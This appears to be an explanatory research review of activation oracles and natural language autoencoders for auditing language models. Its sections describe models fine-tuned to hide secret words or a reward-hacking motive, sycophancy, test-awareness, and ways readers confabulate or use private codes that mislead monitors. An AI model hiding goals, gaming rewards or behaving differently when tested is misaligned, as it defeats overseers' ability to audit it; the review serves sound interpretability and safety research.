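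An agent can also describe a circuit's task correctly without examining the circuit. On 31 of the networks, Khan and colleagues compared their procedure with Claude Code, a general coding agent running on the same Claude model. Both got 77% of the task descriptions right. But Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in 4 it worked out the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

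The Llama-3-8B circuit was harder in a way that InterpBench doesn't test. Some of its components carry information related to the answer, but disabling them makes little difference. Gemini had described InterpBench's tasks and components best, but here it often treated this information as a cause of the answer, and 7 of its 10 descriptions were wrong. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the agents, but Gemini's result is a reason not to choose an agent for real models by its score on small, purpose-built ones.

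## Do models trained to read activations answer questions they had no labels for?

Sometimes they do. Activation oracles have named secrets that researchers trained into a model, although none of the oracles' training questions were about secrets. But when other researchers asked the oracles about an ordinary model's reasoning, the answers were often vague or invented, and many of the correct ones could have come from the surrounding text.

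Nearly all of this evidence concerns new questions rather than larger models. In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues trained a separate oracle for each of four models: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. Their results for Llama-3.3-70B therefore show that the training method works at that size, but not that an oracle trained on a small model could interpret a large one's activations.

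### How an activation oracle works

An activation oracle is normally a copy of its target model with a small set of added weights, and training adjusts only the added weights. To use it, a researcher runs the target on some text and records its activations at one layer, usually halfway through the model. The researcher then gives the oracle a prompt that contains the layer number, one placeholder token per activation, and a question. With three activations from a film review, the prompt might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"

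The oracle processes this prompt as ordinary text for its first two layers. At that point, a program adds each recorded activation to the oracle's own vector at the matching placeholder. If $h_i$ is the oracle's vector at placeholder $i$ and $v_i$ is the recorded activation, the new vector is

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The double bars stand for a vector's length, so the formula rescales the activation to the length of the vector already there. This lets the oracle accept activations of any size, and even the difference between two activations, but it loses any information in the original length. The remaining layers process everything together, and the oracle writes its answer. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing the oracle's vectors instead of adding to them, but at this depth the vectors at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training.

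The approach comes from LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024. They fine-tuned a language model on activations paired with questions and written answers. Costarelli and others (2024) also trained language models to describe activations, including activations from a different model. The training and test tasks for these early models were narrow, and Karvonen and colleagues broadened both.

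### Why the training answers are known

Karvonen and colleagues used about a million training examples of three kinds.

| Task | Examples | Typical question | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Which words come before or after this? | The text itself |
| Classification | 336,000 | Is this a negative review? | Labels from seven existing datasets |
| System prompts | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | A language model that can see the instructions |

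A system prompt is a set of instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation, such as to talk like a pirate. Questions about system prompts are the closest to real interpretability work, because the oracle often receives activations from the conversation alone and has to infer the instructions from their effect on those activations. But even here, the target has processed text that contains the answer.

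All of these answers are facts about text, so nobody had to know how the target works. The drawback, as described earlier, is that an oracle can give many of them by text inversion, which means recovering the nearby text from the activations and answering from that. Karvonen and colleagues tried to limit this by supplying only one activation for two-thirds of the classification examples, because an oracle that receives activations from all of the text can answer many of the questions from the text alone.

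Training on more varied data generally improved results. Karvonen and colleagues compared four stages of training, from an untrained model to the full mixture, on twelve combinations of model and test. The full mixture did best in ten and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. With the total fixed at 400,000 examples, a mixture that included context prediction still beat one without it on most tests of Qwen3-8B, so the improvement didn't come only from having more data.

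The oracles also worked on some inputs that differed modestly from their training data. They answered questions from seven classification datasets they hadn't been trained on, and they could read layers a third and two-thirds of the way through a model after training on layers at a quarter, half and three-quarters. They did much worse on the first tenth of the layers.

### Secrets that researchers planted

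The main tests used models trained to keep a secret. In the Taboo test, 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B had each learned to give clues to a word, such as "moon" or "gold", without stating it. The oracle received activations from a prompt asking for the word, and named it 21% of the time. The best earlier white-box method (one that looks inside the model) did so 4% of the time.

This score depended heavily on the choice of activations. An oracle trained only on system prompts scored 4.4% with activations from the whole prompt and 21.6% with a single activation from the start of the model's reply. Adding all the other training data raised the score by about as much. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor who didn't know a real model's secret would find it hard to work out which activations to use.

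In a second test, Llama-3.3-70B followed hidden instructions given to it in code. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, compared with 52% for the best white-box method. But according to a summary by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, prompting could also make the model reveal the secret, and worked better than the oracle. The oracle did best on a third secret, whether the model took its user to be male or female, which it got right 97% of the time.

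The fourth test gave the oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, a kind of input absent from its training. The fine-tuned models had learned to give bad advice on money, medicine or extreme sports. An AI agent read the oracle's descriptions and guessed what the fine-tuning was about. Its guesses averaged about 2 out of 5, the same as with an earlier white-box method. A score of 2 means identifying the topic but not that the advice was bad. Higher scores may not have been possible, since only one of the six models had become harmful outside its topic.

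Karvonen and colleagues also used their own version of PersonaQA, a test that *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) introduced to rule out text inversion. They fine-tuned target models on biographies of 100 fictional people, randomly assigning each person's favourite food, sport and other details so that the name gave no clue to them. The target then processed only "My name is" and a name, and the oracle had to supply one of the details. On the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with no oracle training to about 14% with the full training mixture. Accuracy was 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, but more varied training made no clear difference there.

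It's hard to tell how good 14% is, because the facts may not be firmly present in the activations. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, but only about 55% when asked about the same facts in yes-or-no form, where guessing gives 50%. On a related dataset, linear probes reached only 25%.

The Taboo and PersonaQA results are the best evidence that oracles can read more from activations than the text of the prompt. The answers appear nowhere in the prompt, and the oracle couldn't have supplied them itself because it was built from the original model, which was never trained on the secret. However, every target model was narrowly fine-tuned, which can leave unusually readable traces. Karvonen and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into most of the fine-tuning data to reduce this risk.

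### Questions about a model's reasoning

In March 2026, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried the released oracles on more realistic tasks in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, mostly with Qwen3-32B as the target. They asked the oracles what the model was uncertain about, or what alternatives it was considering, as it worked through problems in mathematics, physics and logic. A language model judged 49.4% of the answers vague or generic. For example, the oracle would report that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which is true of almost any mathematics problem.

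More specific answers were often wrong. While the target was working on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle described it as considering "the number of eggs laid by the first and second hens". Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) report an even clearer case of confabulation in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. They trained an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter target and tested it on 250 one-sentence summaries of medical notes. It named 1% of the patients correctly and invented names for the other 99%. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that such answers come with no indication of how certain they are.

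Correct answers can also mislead, because they may come from text inversion. If a model has just written about modular arithmetic and the oracle answers that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, the oracle may only have recovered the phrase "modular arithmetic" from the activations, and an auditor could have read that in the transcript. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats this shortcut as an unsolved problem in evaluating such tools. To rule out this shortcut, Jakkli and colleagues designed three tasks that text inversion can't solve.

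In the simplest test, the target model was about to answer an arithmetic problem without writing out any reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the answer. The oracle kept giving the same few numbers, mainly 10 and 12, even for 1 + 1 and for problems whose correct answers were 138 and −8,369.

The second task was to detect sycophancy. The researchers chose questions on which Qwen changed its answer when the user hinted at a preference, then defended the new answer without mentioning the hint. The oracle had to distinguish these cases from ones without a hint. Its AUC was between 0.55 and 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing, while a probe on the same activations reached 0.77. This comparison is weak because the researchers scored the probe on its training data. The test also had only 10 prompts with a hint and 10 without. If each prompt counts as one case, an AUC of 0.60 has a standard error of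 about 0.13.

The third task is the most informative because it holds the text constant. The researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one lacking a fact needed to solve it. They found 54 phrases in the target's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", that don't reveal whether a fact is missing. In one condition, the target worked on the incomplete problem, but the researchers replaced its words at the tested point with a phrase from the complete version.

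| Problem | Words at the tested point | Oracle reported missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The target's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The target's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete version | 57% |

The first and third conditions have identical words but different underlying problems, and the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 pairs. It also reported missing information in most cases where nothing was missing, and almost never identified the missing fact. The oracle clearly wasn't detecting the difference between the two situations, but there may have been no difference to detect, because the target may not have represented the missing fact at those words. A probe trained on the same activations could have settled whether it did.

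Jakkli and colleagues also asked the oracle why the target was about to go back on a step in its reasoning. Only about 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after they removed answers that a language model could guess from the preceding text. In 15 further cases, they edited the earlier reasoning so that the target went back for a different reason, while keeping the words at the tested point the same. The oracle's answer changed correctly in 8 cases, but in all 8 it repeated a keyword from just before the tested point.

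### Settings where the oracles worked

The same researchers found that the oracles did well on some tasks, most of which resembled the training. Given a few activations from the target's reasoning, the oracle predicted the preceding words with a score of 0.45 and the following words with a score of 0.38, where 1 is perfect. A language model given the words at those positions scored 0.20 and 0.30.

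The oracle also picked the right one of four possible reasons for a change of direction 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw the same words. The test had 15 questions, so the difference is three answers.

The oracle's most striking success was detecting steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The researchers added a "pirate" vector so weakly that the target's replies looked normal, and a language model that read the replies detected nothing. The oracle, however, described the target as thinking about the sea and eager for adventure. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that this ability to detect steering may explain the good results on planted secrets, because narrow fine-tuning may also work by adding a strong, constant push to the activations. If so, oracles are good at detecting that kind of change but not at following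 the steps of ordinary reasoning.

### The target's knowledge or the reader's own

An oracle is a capable language model, so it may answer correctly without using the activations. A simple test is to ask the same question with no activations inserted. Jakkli and colleagues did this in a small study of topics censored in China, including the 1989 killings at Tiananmen Square. They asked the oracle whether the target was hiding information, three times for each of three topics. Its answers identified censorship in five of nine trials with activations and seven of nine without them. The researchers suspect that training had weakened the oracle's own censorship, so its answers drew on facts it had already learned.

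Li and colleagues studied this problem more thoroughly, using 8-billion-parameter readers trained by the LatentQA method. In a common benchmark, the target model processes the name of a country, for instance, and the reader has to name the currency. The reader for Llama averaged 64% over six kinds of question, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama that received the text instead of the activations. With Ministral, the text-only copy did better than the reader, averaging 68% to the reader's 61%.

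They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. Its answers were again about 64% correct on average. The benchmark therefore can't distinguish a reader that reports the target's knowledge from one that recovers the text and answers from its own knowledge.

PersonaQA can test whether the reader, the model trained to read activations, gets its answers from the target model's activations, because the target learns facts that the reader doesn't have. When people's details fitted the stereotypes of their names, the reader got 72% of their home countries right. When the details were shuffled, it got no more than 8% right on any attribute, and its answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned. When both the names and the details were invented, it scored zero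 on every attribute.

In a last pair of experiments, Li and colleagues taught a reader the invented facts. Its accuracy across the six attributes then averaged 24% when the target had also learned the facts and 27% when the target had never seen them. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so a guess would sometimes be right. What the target had learned seems to have made little difference to the reader's answers.

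These were LatentQA readers, so the result doesn't apply directly to activation oracles. Oracles have broader training, which helped on Karvonen and colleagues' version of the shuffled test. But they have the same weakness in principle. Anthropic gives the example of a model whose activations encode several clues that a user is Irish, but not the conclusion itself. An oracle could infer the conclusion from those clues and wrongly report that the model encodes it.

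### Small readers and larger targets

The shared reader described earlier, from *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, can get information out of a larger model through a converter trained for that model. The reader has 4 billion parameters, and it answered questions about short texts from the activations of four target models with 4 to 34 billion parameters. It scored highest on the largest target, so size alone wasn't an obstacle. It did much worse at recalling facts and summarising when the researchers removed the activations, so it was relying on them.

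One model's activations aren't always easy for another model to read. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations without a separate converter, and it got at most 20% right on any kind of question in their benchmark. Llama got between 41% and 84% when reading its own activations.

Zhao and colleagues went further than *Universal Activation Verbalizer* by making their reader's explicit goal to reconstruct the input text. A separate model answers questions from the reconstruction alone, so a user can see what each answer is based on. They then trained the reader to produce reconstructions that led to better answers. After this training, a 4-billion-parameter reader scored 0.64 on a 24-billion-parameter target, compared with 0.52 for the best rival reader, which was built from the target itself.

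The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new reader, because the language model that scored the test had also supplied the training rewards. About 30% of the reader's outputs were highly repetitive. On the medical summaries, a version built from the 8-billion-parameter target invented names for only 10% of patients but got just 3% right.

Both projects needed training data from the larger model. This data was easy to get because the questions were about the input text, which researchers always have. Neither project tested whether the small reader could find a secret or a hidden goal in the larger model.

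### Training an oracle on the suspect model

Karvonen and colleagues tested an oracle trained on a clean version of the target model. Someone auditing a suspect model may not have a clean version, and would then have to train the oracle on the suspect model itself. Bersia and Gaintseva studied this situation using copies of Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five words.

Training on a model that hid a word cut an oracle's success at naming that word from 94% to 35%. Oracles trained on a model hiding a different word scored 71%. So training on a fine-tuned model lowered success somewhat whichever word it hid, but most of the loss was specific to the hidden word. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a model hiding just one of them tended to miss that word and name the other.

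A probe on one of the oracle's late layers could usually identify the missing word, but the oracle gave that word a low probability as an answer and was often confident in a wrong one. Bersia and Gaintseva then undid the changes from training a few layers at a time. Undoing them in layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the right answer, so the oracle seems to fail at turning the information it has into an answer.

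The training labels may explain why this happens. Every activation from a model hiding "leaf" may carry some trace of that word, but the correct answers in training are about film reviews or neighbouring text and almost never mention it. An oracle can therefore ignore the trace without doing worse in training. If this is right, the oracle learns to ignore whatever is always present in its target model, which might include a hidden goal.

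The evidence is limited to one model and five words. The effect was clearest in models that gave helpful clues and had no ordinary conversation in their fine-tuning data. Every oracle did worse on models trained to refuse all questions about the word, and the differences between oracles were smaller. The researchers also inserted activations at layer 18 rather than after the second layer, and nobody has tested whether this contributed to the effect.

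### Can better training data fix the problems?

Jakkli and colleagues blame the current training data and methods rather than the idea itself. The later conference version of their work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, says the limitations "look fixable". In June 2026, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested whether they are in *Building Better Activation Oracles*.

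They suspected that the system-prompt questions encouraged vague answers, because a single activation may not contain the detail needed to answer them. The oracle would then learn to guess. To replace those questions, they had a language model split a piece of the target's reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The model tried to choose questions that were hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the target's activations on that text. The right answer came from the second part.

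*Building Better Activation Oracles* introduces AObench, a set of eleven tests that includes Taboo, PersonaQA, sycophancy and the prediction of arithmetic answers. Scores are adjusted so that chance is 0. Changing only the question set raised the overall score from 0.24 to 0.31. Also training on text the target had written, supplying activations from five neighbouring layers, and doubling the strength of the inserted activations raised it to 0.44. It is unclear how much the extra layers contributed, because the paper's conference abstract reports no substantial gain from them.

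The new oracles scored 85% on a combined measure of avoiding false statements, up from 69%, and 0.21 on a measure of specific answers, up from 0.08. This supports the view that vague and made-up answers come largely from the training data. But Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and say the oracles still hallucinate often.

Bauer and colleagues also dispute some of the earlier negative results. On their own sycophancy test, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, but its AUC was 0.83. It tended to answer "no" to everything, but gave "yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic cases. They conclude that this bias toward "no" largely explains the earlier near-chance result. It can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues had already reported AUC, which such a bias doesn't affect. The two groups also used different test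 cases, and Bauer and colleagues worked mainly with a smaller model. The wording of a question clearly matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which used an oracle to ask whether a model believed it was being tested, put the two possible answers in both orders and compared their probabilities.

The original oracle also did better with more activations. When it was asked to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to change direction, it averaged 1.3 out of 5 with one activation and 2.1 with fifty. With fifty, it scored higher than Qwen3-8B itself, which was given the full text and asked the same question. This is some evidence that an oracle can add to what the transcript reveals.

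Other results make it less clear that oracles detect anything a simpler method would miss. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles for particular tasks, the oracles could match linear probes but never clearly beat them. Early in the project, they also trained a model on the same questions but gave it the preceding text instead of activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They don't consider this strong evidence, because they ran the comparison only once and were unsure of it. But it is the most important comparison for anyone who could read the transcript instead.

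The most encouraging result comes from an AObench test that, like the missing-information task, presents the same words in different contexts. The improved oracles were substantially better at giving different answers when the contexts differed. An oracle that only recovered those words couldn't do this, although one that recovered earlier text could do it too.

Better data may therefore fix the vagueness and some of the made-up content, but reading a model's hidden state is harder because the right answers are scarce. The new questions are still about text, although that text comes later. Bauer and colleagues tried to go beyond such questions by having a language model judge the oracle's answers and rewarding the good ones, but the judge couldn't reliably tell good from bad. They also propose training oracles on fine-tuned models, but this could produce the blind spots that Bersia and Gaintseva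 found. In the longer run, Bauer and colleagues expect more from natural language autoencoders, which can learn from activations without question-and-answer labels.

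## Does training without labels remove the problem?

Training without labels removes only part of the problem. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns directly from the target model's activations, and nobody has to know what those activations mean, so it can be trained on the largest models without first learning from a small, labelled one. But its training rewards text from which another model can rebuild the activation, whether or not the text is true. When researchers checked specific claims in NLA explanations against the target's input, most were false or unsupported.

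### How an NLA learns

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained NLAs for three of Anthropic's models: Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. An NLA has two parts, both built from copies of the target. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a few short passages, called an explanation. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and outputs a vector. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the explanation and $R(z)$ the reconstructor's output, training minimises

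$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which favours explanations that lead to a smaller error, with a penalty for drifting too far from its initial style. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The three Claude NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

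Anthropic has used NLAs to audit Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA explanations referred to Russian well before the reply began, so the researchers suspected faulty training data and then found examples that paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. An activation oracle could have helped only if someone had thought to ask it about the user's native language.

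An NLA still has to be trained for each target model, which takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Each explanation can run to about 500 tokens, so explaining every token of a long transcript is impractical. Some of the training can be reused across versions of a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions but did not study this carefully. Blasi Núñez and colleagues applied NLAs to the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, and recovered the secret word from most of the Taboo models they tried.

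### The labels that remain

NLA training doesn't work well when it starts from a plain copy of the target, which has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense when given one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which both parts learn from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Opus reads a piece of text and lists what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. These summaries are proxy labels, because Opus is guessing about the target without seeing its activations. The warm start typically brings the FVE to 0.3 or 0.4. Without it, some early runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose.

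In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tested how much these guesses matter by changing them. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, they ended every summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that is always the same takes up space without helping to identify the activation.

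False summaries were harder to correct. Zhang and Turner asked Claude to make every statement in the summaries false, then trained the NLA as usual. It reached an FVE of 0.68, close to the 0.70 of a normal NLA, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. So two NLAs can have almost the same FVE even though one's claims fit the text about ten times as often.

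The false summaries still contained some information, because Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. That word may be most of what the reconstructor needs. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. These experiments used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents.

### How often the claims are false

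Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims against the text. According to Zhang and Turner, the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. False claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, the explanation of a passage about Korean historical records included a chronicle that does not appear in the passage.

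Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. They also tested whether a judge given only the explanation could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Right continuation picked |
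|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 98% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76% | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% | 99% |

The explanations contain a lot of information about the text, even though most of their claims fail the check. The check is somewhat harsh, because the judge had only the text before the activation and could mark a correct prediction of what comes next as unsupported. Confabulation shows no sign of getting worse with model size, though the four models also differ in other ways.

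Whether training makes confabulation worse is less clear. In the Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning. Zhang and Turner saw the share of plausible claims fall from 21% to 7.6%, and Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved in all three models they retrained. The studies used different targets and judges, and either difference could explain the disagreement. But none found that better reconstruction made the claims more accurate.

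Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest reading explanations for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, because recurring claims were more often true. This advice is based on claims about the text, and nobody has shown that it also works for claims about what the model is thinking, which can't be checked in the same way.

### Editing explanations and auditing a model

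Stronger evidence comes from experiments that change the target's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The NLA explanation at the line break suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". They edited the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the vectors to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

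In a second experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers but the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers much more common. This edit is more convincing than the first because it doesn't mention the answer it produces. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

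Anthropic also ran an auditing game on a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to discover this motive from the target's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

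This is an improvement on a hard task, but most audits still failed. An NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint revealed the motive, while NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits but not the motive. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The NLA also didn't help agents that could search only the pretraining data, where they quickly found documents about the flaws, though it did help agents that could search all of the target's training data.

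The researchers had built this NLA from the suspect model itself. Bersia and Gaintseva found that activation oracles built this way could miss a hidden word, and an NLA could similarly miss a hidden goal. If the goal adds the same vector to every activation, the reconstructor can learn to add that vector itself, so the explanation needn't mention the goal. In this experiment, references to the motive generally became more common during training, so the problem didn't prevent its discovery.

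### Identifying an activation without describing it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't require an explanation to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that reconstruction therefore tests the wrong thing. Suppose an explanation links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry", then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. An auditor wants to know the second part, but the reconstructor may need only the first to find the right vector. If so, deleting the second part or replacing it with a similarly worded false account would hardly change the score.

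Deleting a true claim from an explanation hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which seems to count against this objection because it shows that the score depends on truth to some extent. But deleting a false claim related to the text also hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* takes this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject, and that deleting true claims hurts most because they are closest. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment didn't test claims about the model's thinking.

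The same difficulty affects one of the main uses of NLAs, detecting whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Anthropic reports signs of this suspicion on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The measure also fell when the researchers rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. These results show that the explanations track some difference between tests and real use, but a state that represented only how artificial a prompt looks, rather than a belief about being tested, would give the same results.

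Denamganaï (2026) proves a general version of the objection in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Suppose a verbalizer consistently wrote "cat" for dogs and "dog" for cats, and the reconstructor swapped the words back before rebuilding the activation. The reconstruction scores would stay the same, but the explanations would mislead a reader. So even a perfect reconstruction score cannot guarantee that a reader will learn the truth.

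Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations and translating them into French, which lowered the FVE only slightly. That makes a code based on particular wording unlikely, but a consistent swap of meanings could survive translation. Denamganaï looked for private conventions by using a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer, and found some in the NLA for Gemma-3-12B but none in Qwen2.5-7B's. Readers of both still had trouble separating true statements from false ones.

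In that test, a language model read an explanation and had to pick the true account of a conversation from close but false alternatives. On a scale where 0% is its score with mismatched evidence and 100% is perfect, it scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. With the transcript, it scored 92% to 100%. Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which can't be determined from the transcript. A linear probe could detect this in the activations, but the explanations never mentioned the hint.

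### Training the target to be readable

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced 1,517 specific claims from the Qwen2.5-7B NLA with false alternatives, one at a time, and measured whether reconstruction got worse. It got noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. The share of claims that reconstruction depends on is probably higher, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. But even if this test also detects only 28% of the claims that matter to reconstruction, the true share would be only 7% or 8%.

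Part of the problem may be that the activation doesn't contain the details. Probes recovered the general topic about three times as well as specific facts. If the details are missing, a verbalizer trained to write several detailed passages will make them up. Rewarding it for claims that affect reconstruction didn't help, because it learned to restructure its sentences instead.

Dingeto proposes changing the target model. The method, called RECAP, trains the target on its usual task while small linear classifiers try to read chosen facts from one of its layers:

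$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{language}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}}$$

The second term, weighted by $w$, is small when the classifiers are right, so the target learns to keep the chosen facts easy to read. In small models trained on template stories, a newly trained NLA then stated those facts correctly almost every time. With ordinary training, the NLAs had developed private codes in all five runs, using false wording that the reconstructor relied on, but these codes disappeared under RECAP.

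The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model. Each chosen fact was whether one of 64 words had appeared in the recent text. New probes read these facts well (an AUC of 0.95 or more, up from about 0.8), but only 44% of the words a new verbalizer stated were correct, compared with 6% for an ordinary model. The probes were useful for checking the verbalizer, ranking its true statements above its false ones with an AUC of 0.96. The AUC was still 0.95 when Dingeto edited explanations to include false statements that would reconstruct well.

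Keeping 64 words readable did not measurably worsen the model's predictions. With 512 words, the probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by roughly 13% to 18% on average. The readability also faded within a few hundred steps of further training unless the classifiers stayed in place.

RECAP reintroduces labels, since someone has to choose the facts and know the right answers during training. That is easy for words in a text but much harder for a hidden goal. A fact that can be read from the model may also have no effect on its behaviour. When Dingeto intervened on the layer that held the chosen facts, the model's output barely changed. Nobody has tested the method on a large model.

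### Better rewards and longer training

Lek and colleagues changed the reward instead. Because NLA training scales every activation to length 1, the lowest possible average error for an explanation $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z)\rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that $z$ could describe. Suppose an activation points north, south, east or west with equal probability. An explanation that narrows this to east or west is informative, but the average is zero both before and after, so it earns no reward. Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards explanations that help remove the noise. Knowing that the answer is east or west then helps. Unsupported claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for a third model, with little change in how useful the explanations were. Most claims were still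 unsupported.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) examines which auditing abilities improve with training, using Qwen3-8B. Everything it measured improved during the first 100 steps. Over the next 400, the NLAs got better at revealing secret words but worse at identifying the period in which a book was written and at describing how the model solved a mathematics problem. Reconstruction kept improving throughout. The declines may have occurred because explanations have limited space, and details that help rebuild the activation displaced details that help an auditor. The ability to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stayed flat after the early gains, possibly because the activations don't contain this information.

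They also found evidence that NLAs can reveal knowledge a model doesn't express. Qwen3-8B was usually better at guessing a writer's age or native language, or a book's period, from the NLA's explanations than from the text itself. But when both saw only the text, the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen, so the advantage of using the explanations may shrink in larger models.

The verbalizer improved in several abilities when it received activations from many layers and a summary of earlier positions. To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added a language model that judged each explanation against the text and its likely continuations. Using this judge for the last fifty steps of training made the claims about the text substantially more accurate. Using it throughout training made the explanations vague, because vague claims are less likely to be wrong.

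The judge is another source of proxy labels, and it can only reward or penalise what it can check. It was instructed to ignore claims about the model's inner state. NLAs have extended readable explanations to models as large as Opus 4.6, where nobody has labels, but the individual statements that an auditor most wants to rely on are still unchecked.

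## How can such a tool be audited where the right answer is unknown?

When nobody knows the right answers, an auditor can still test the tool on related cases where part of the answer is known. There are five main tests. Starting with the controls makes sense because they take little work and a tool that fails them isn't worth testing further.

| Test | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
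|---|---|---|
| Controls | The tool would do as well without the target's internals | The tool may misread those internals |
| Held-out families and sizes | The tool works only on close relatives of its training models | It may fail above the largest labelled model |
| Planted properties | The tool is blind to such properties in this target | It may miss properties that arose naturally |
| Interventions | What the tool describes has no effect on the target | Another description may fit equally well |
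| Confidence checks | The tool's confidence is meaningless on known cases | It may be confidently wrong on an unfamiliar case |

### Controls

The simplest control is to remove the target model's activations and ask the same questions. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* uses the Taboo test, where the rest of the oracle's input is the same for all 20 hidden words, so an oracle without activations can't be right more than 5% of the time. All four oracles in the study beat this with activations. On questions about real events, an oracle may have learned the answer in training, as in the small censorship test, where it did no worse without activations.

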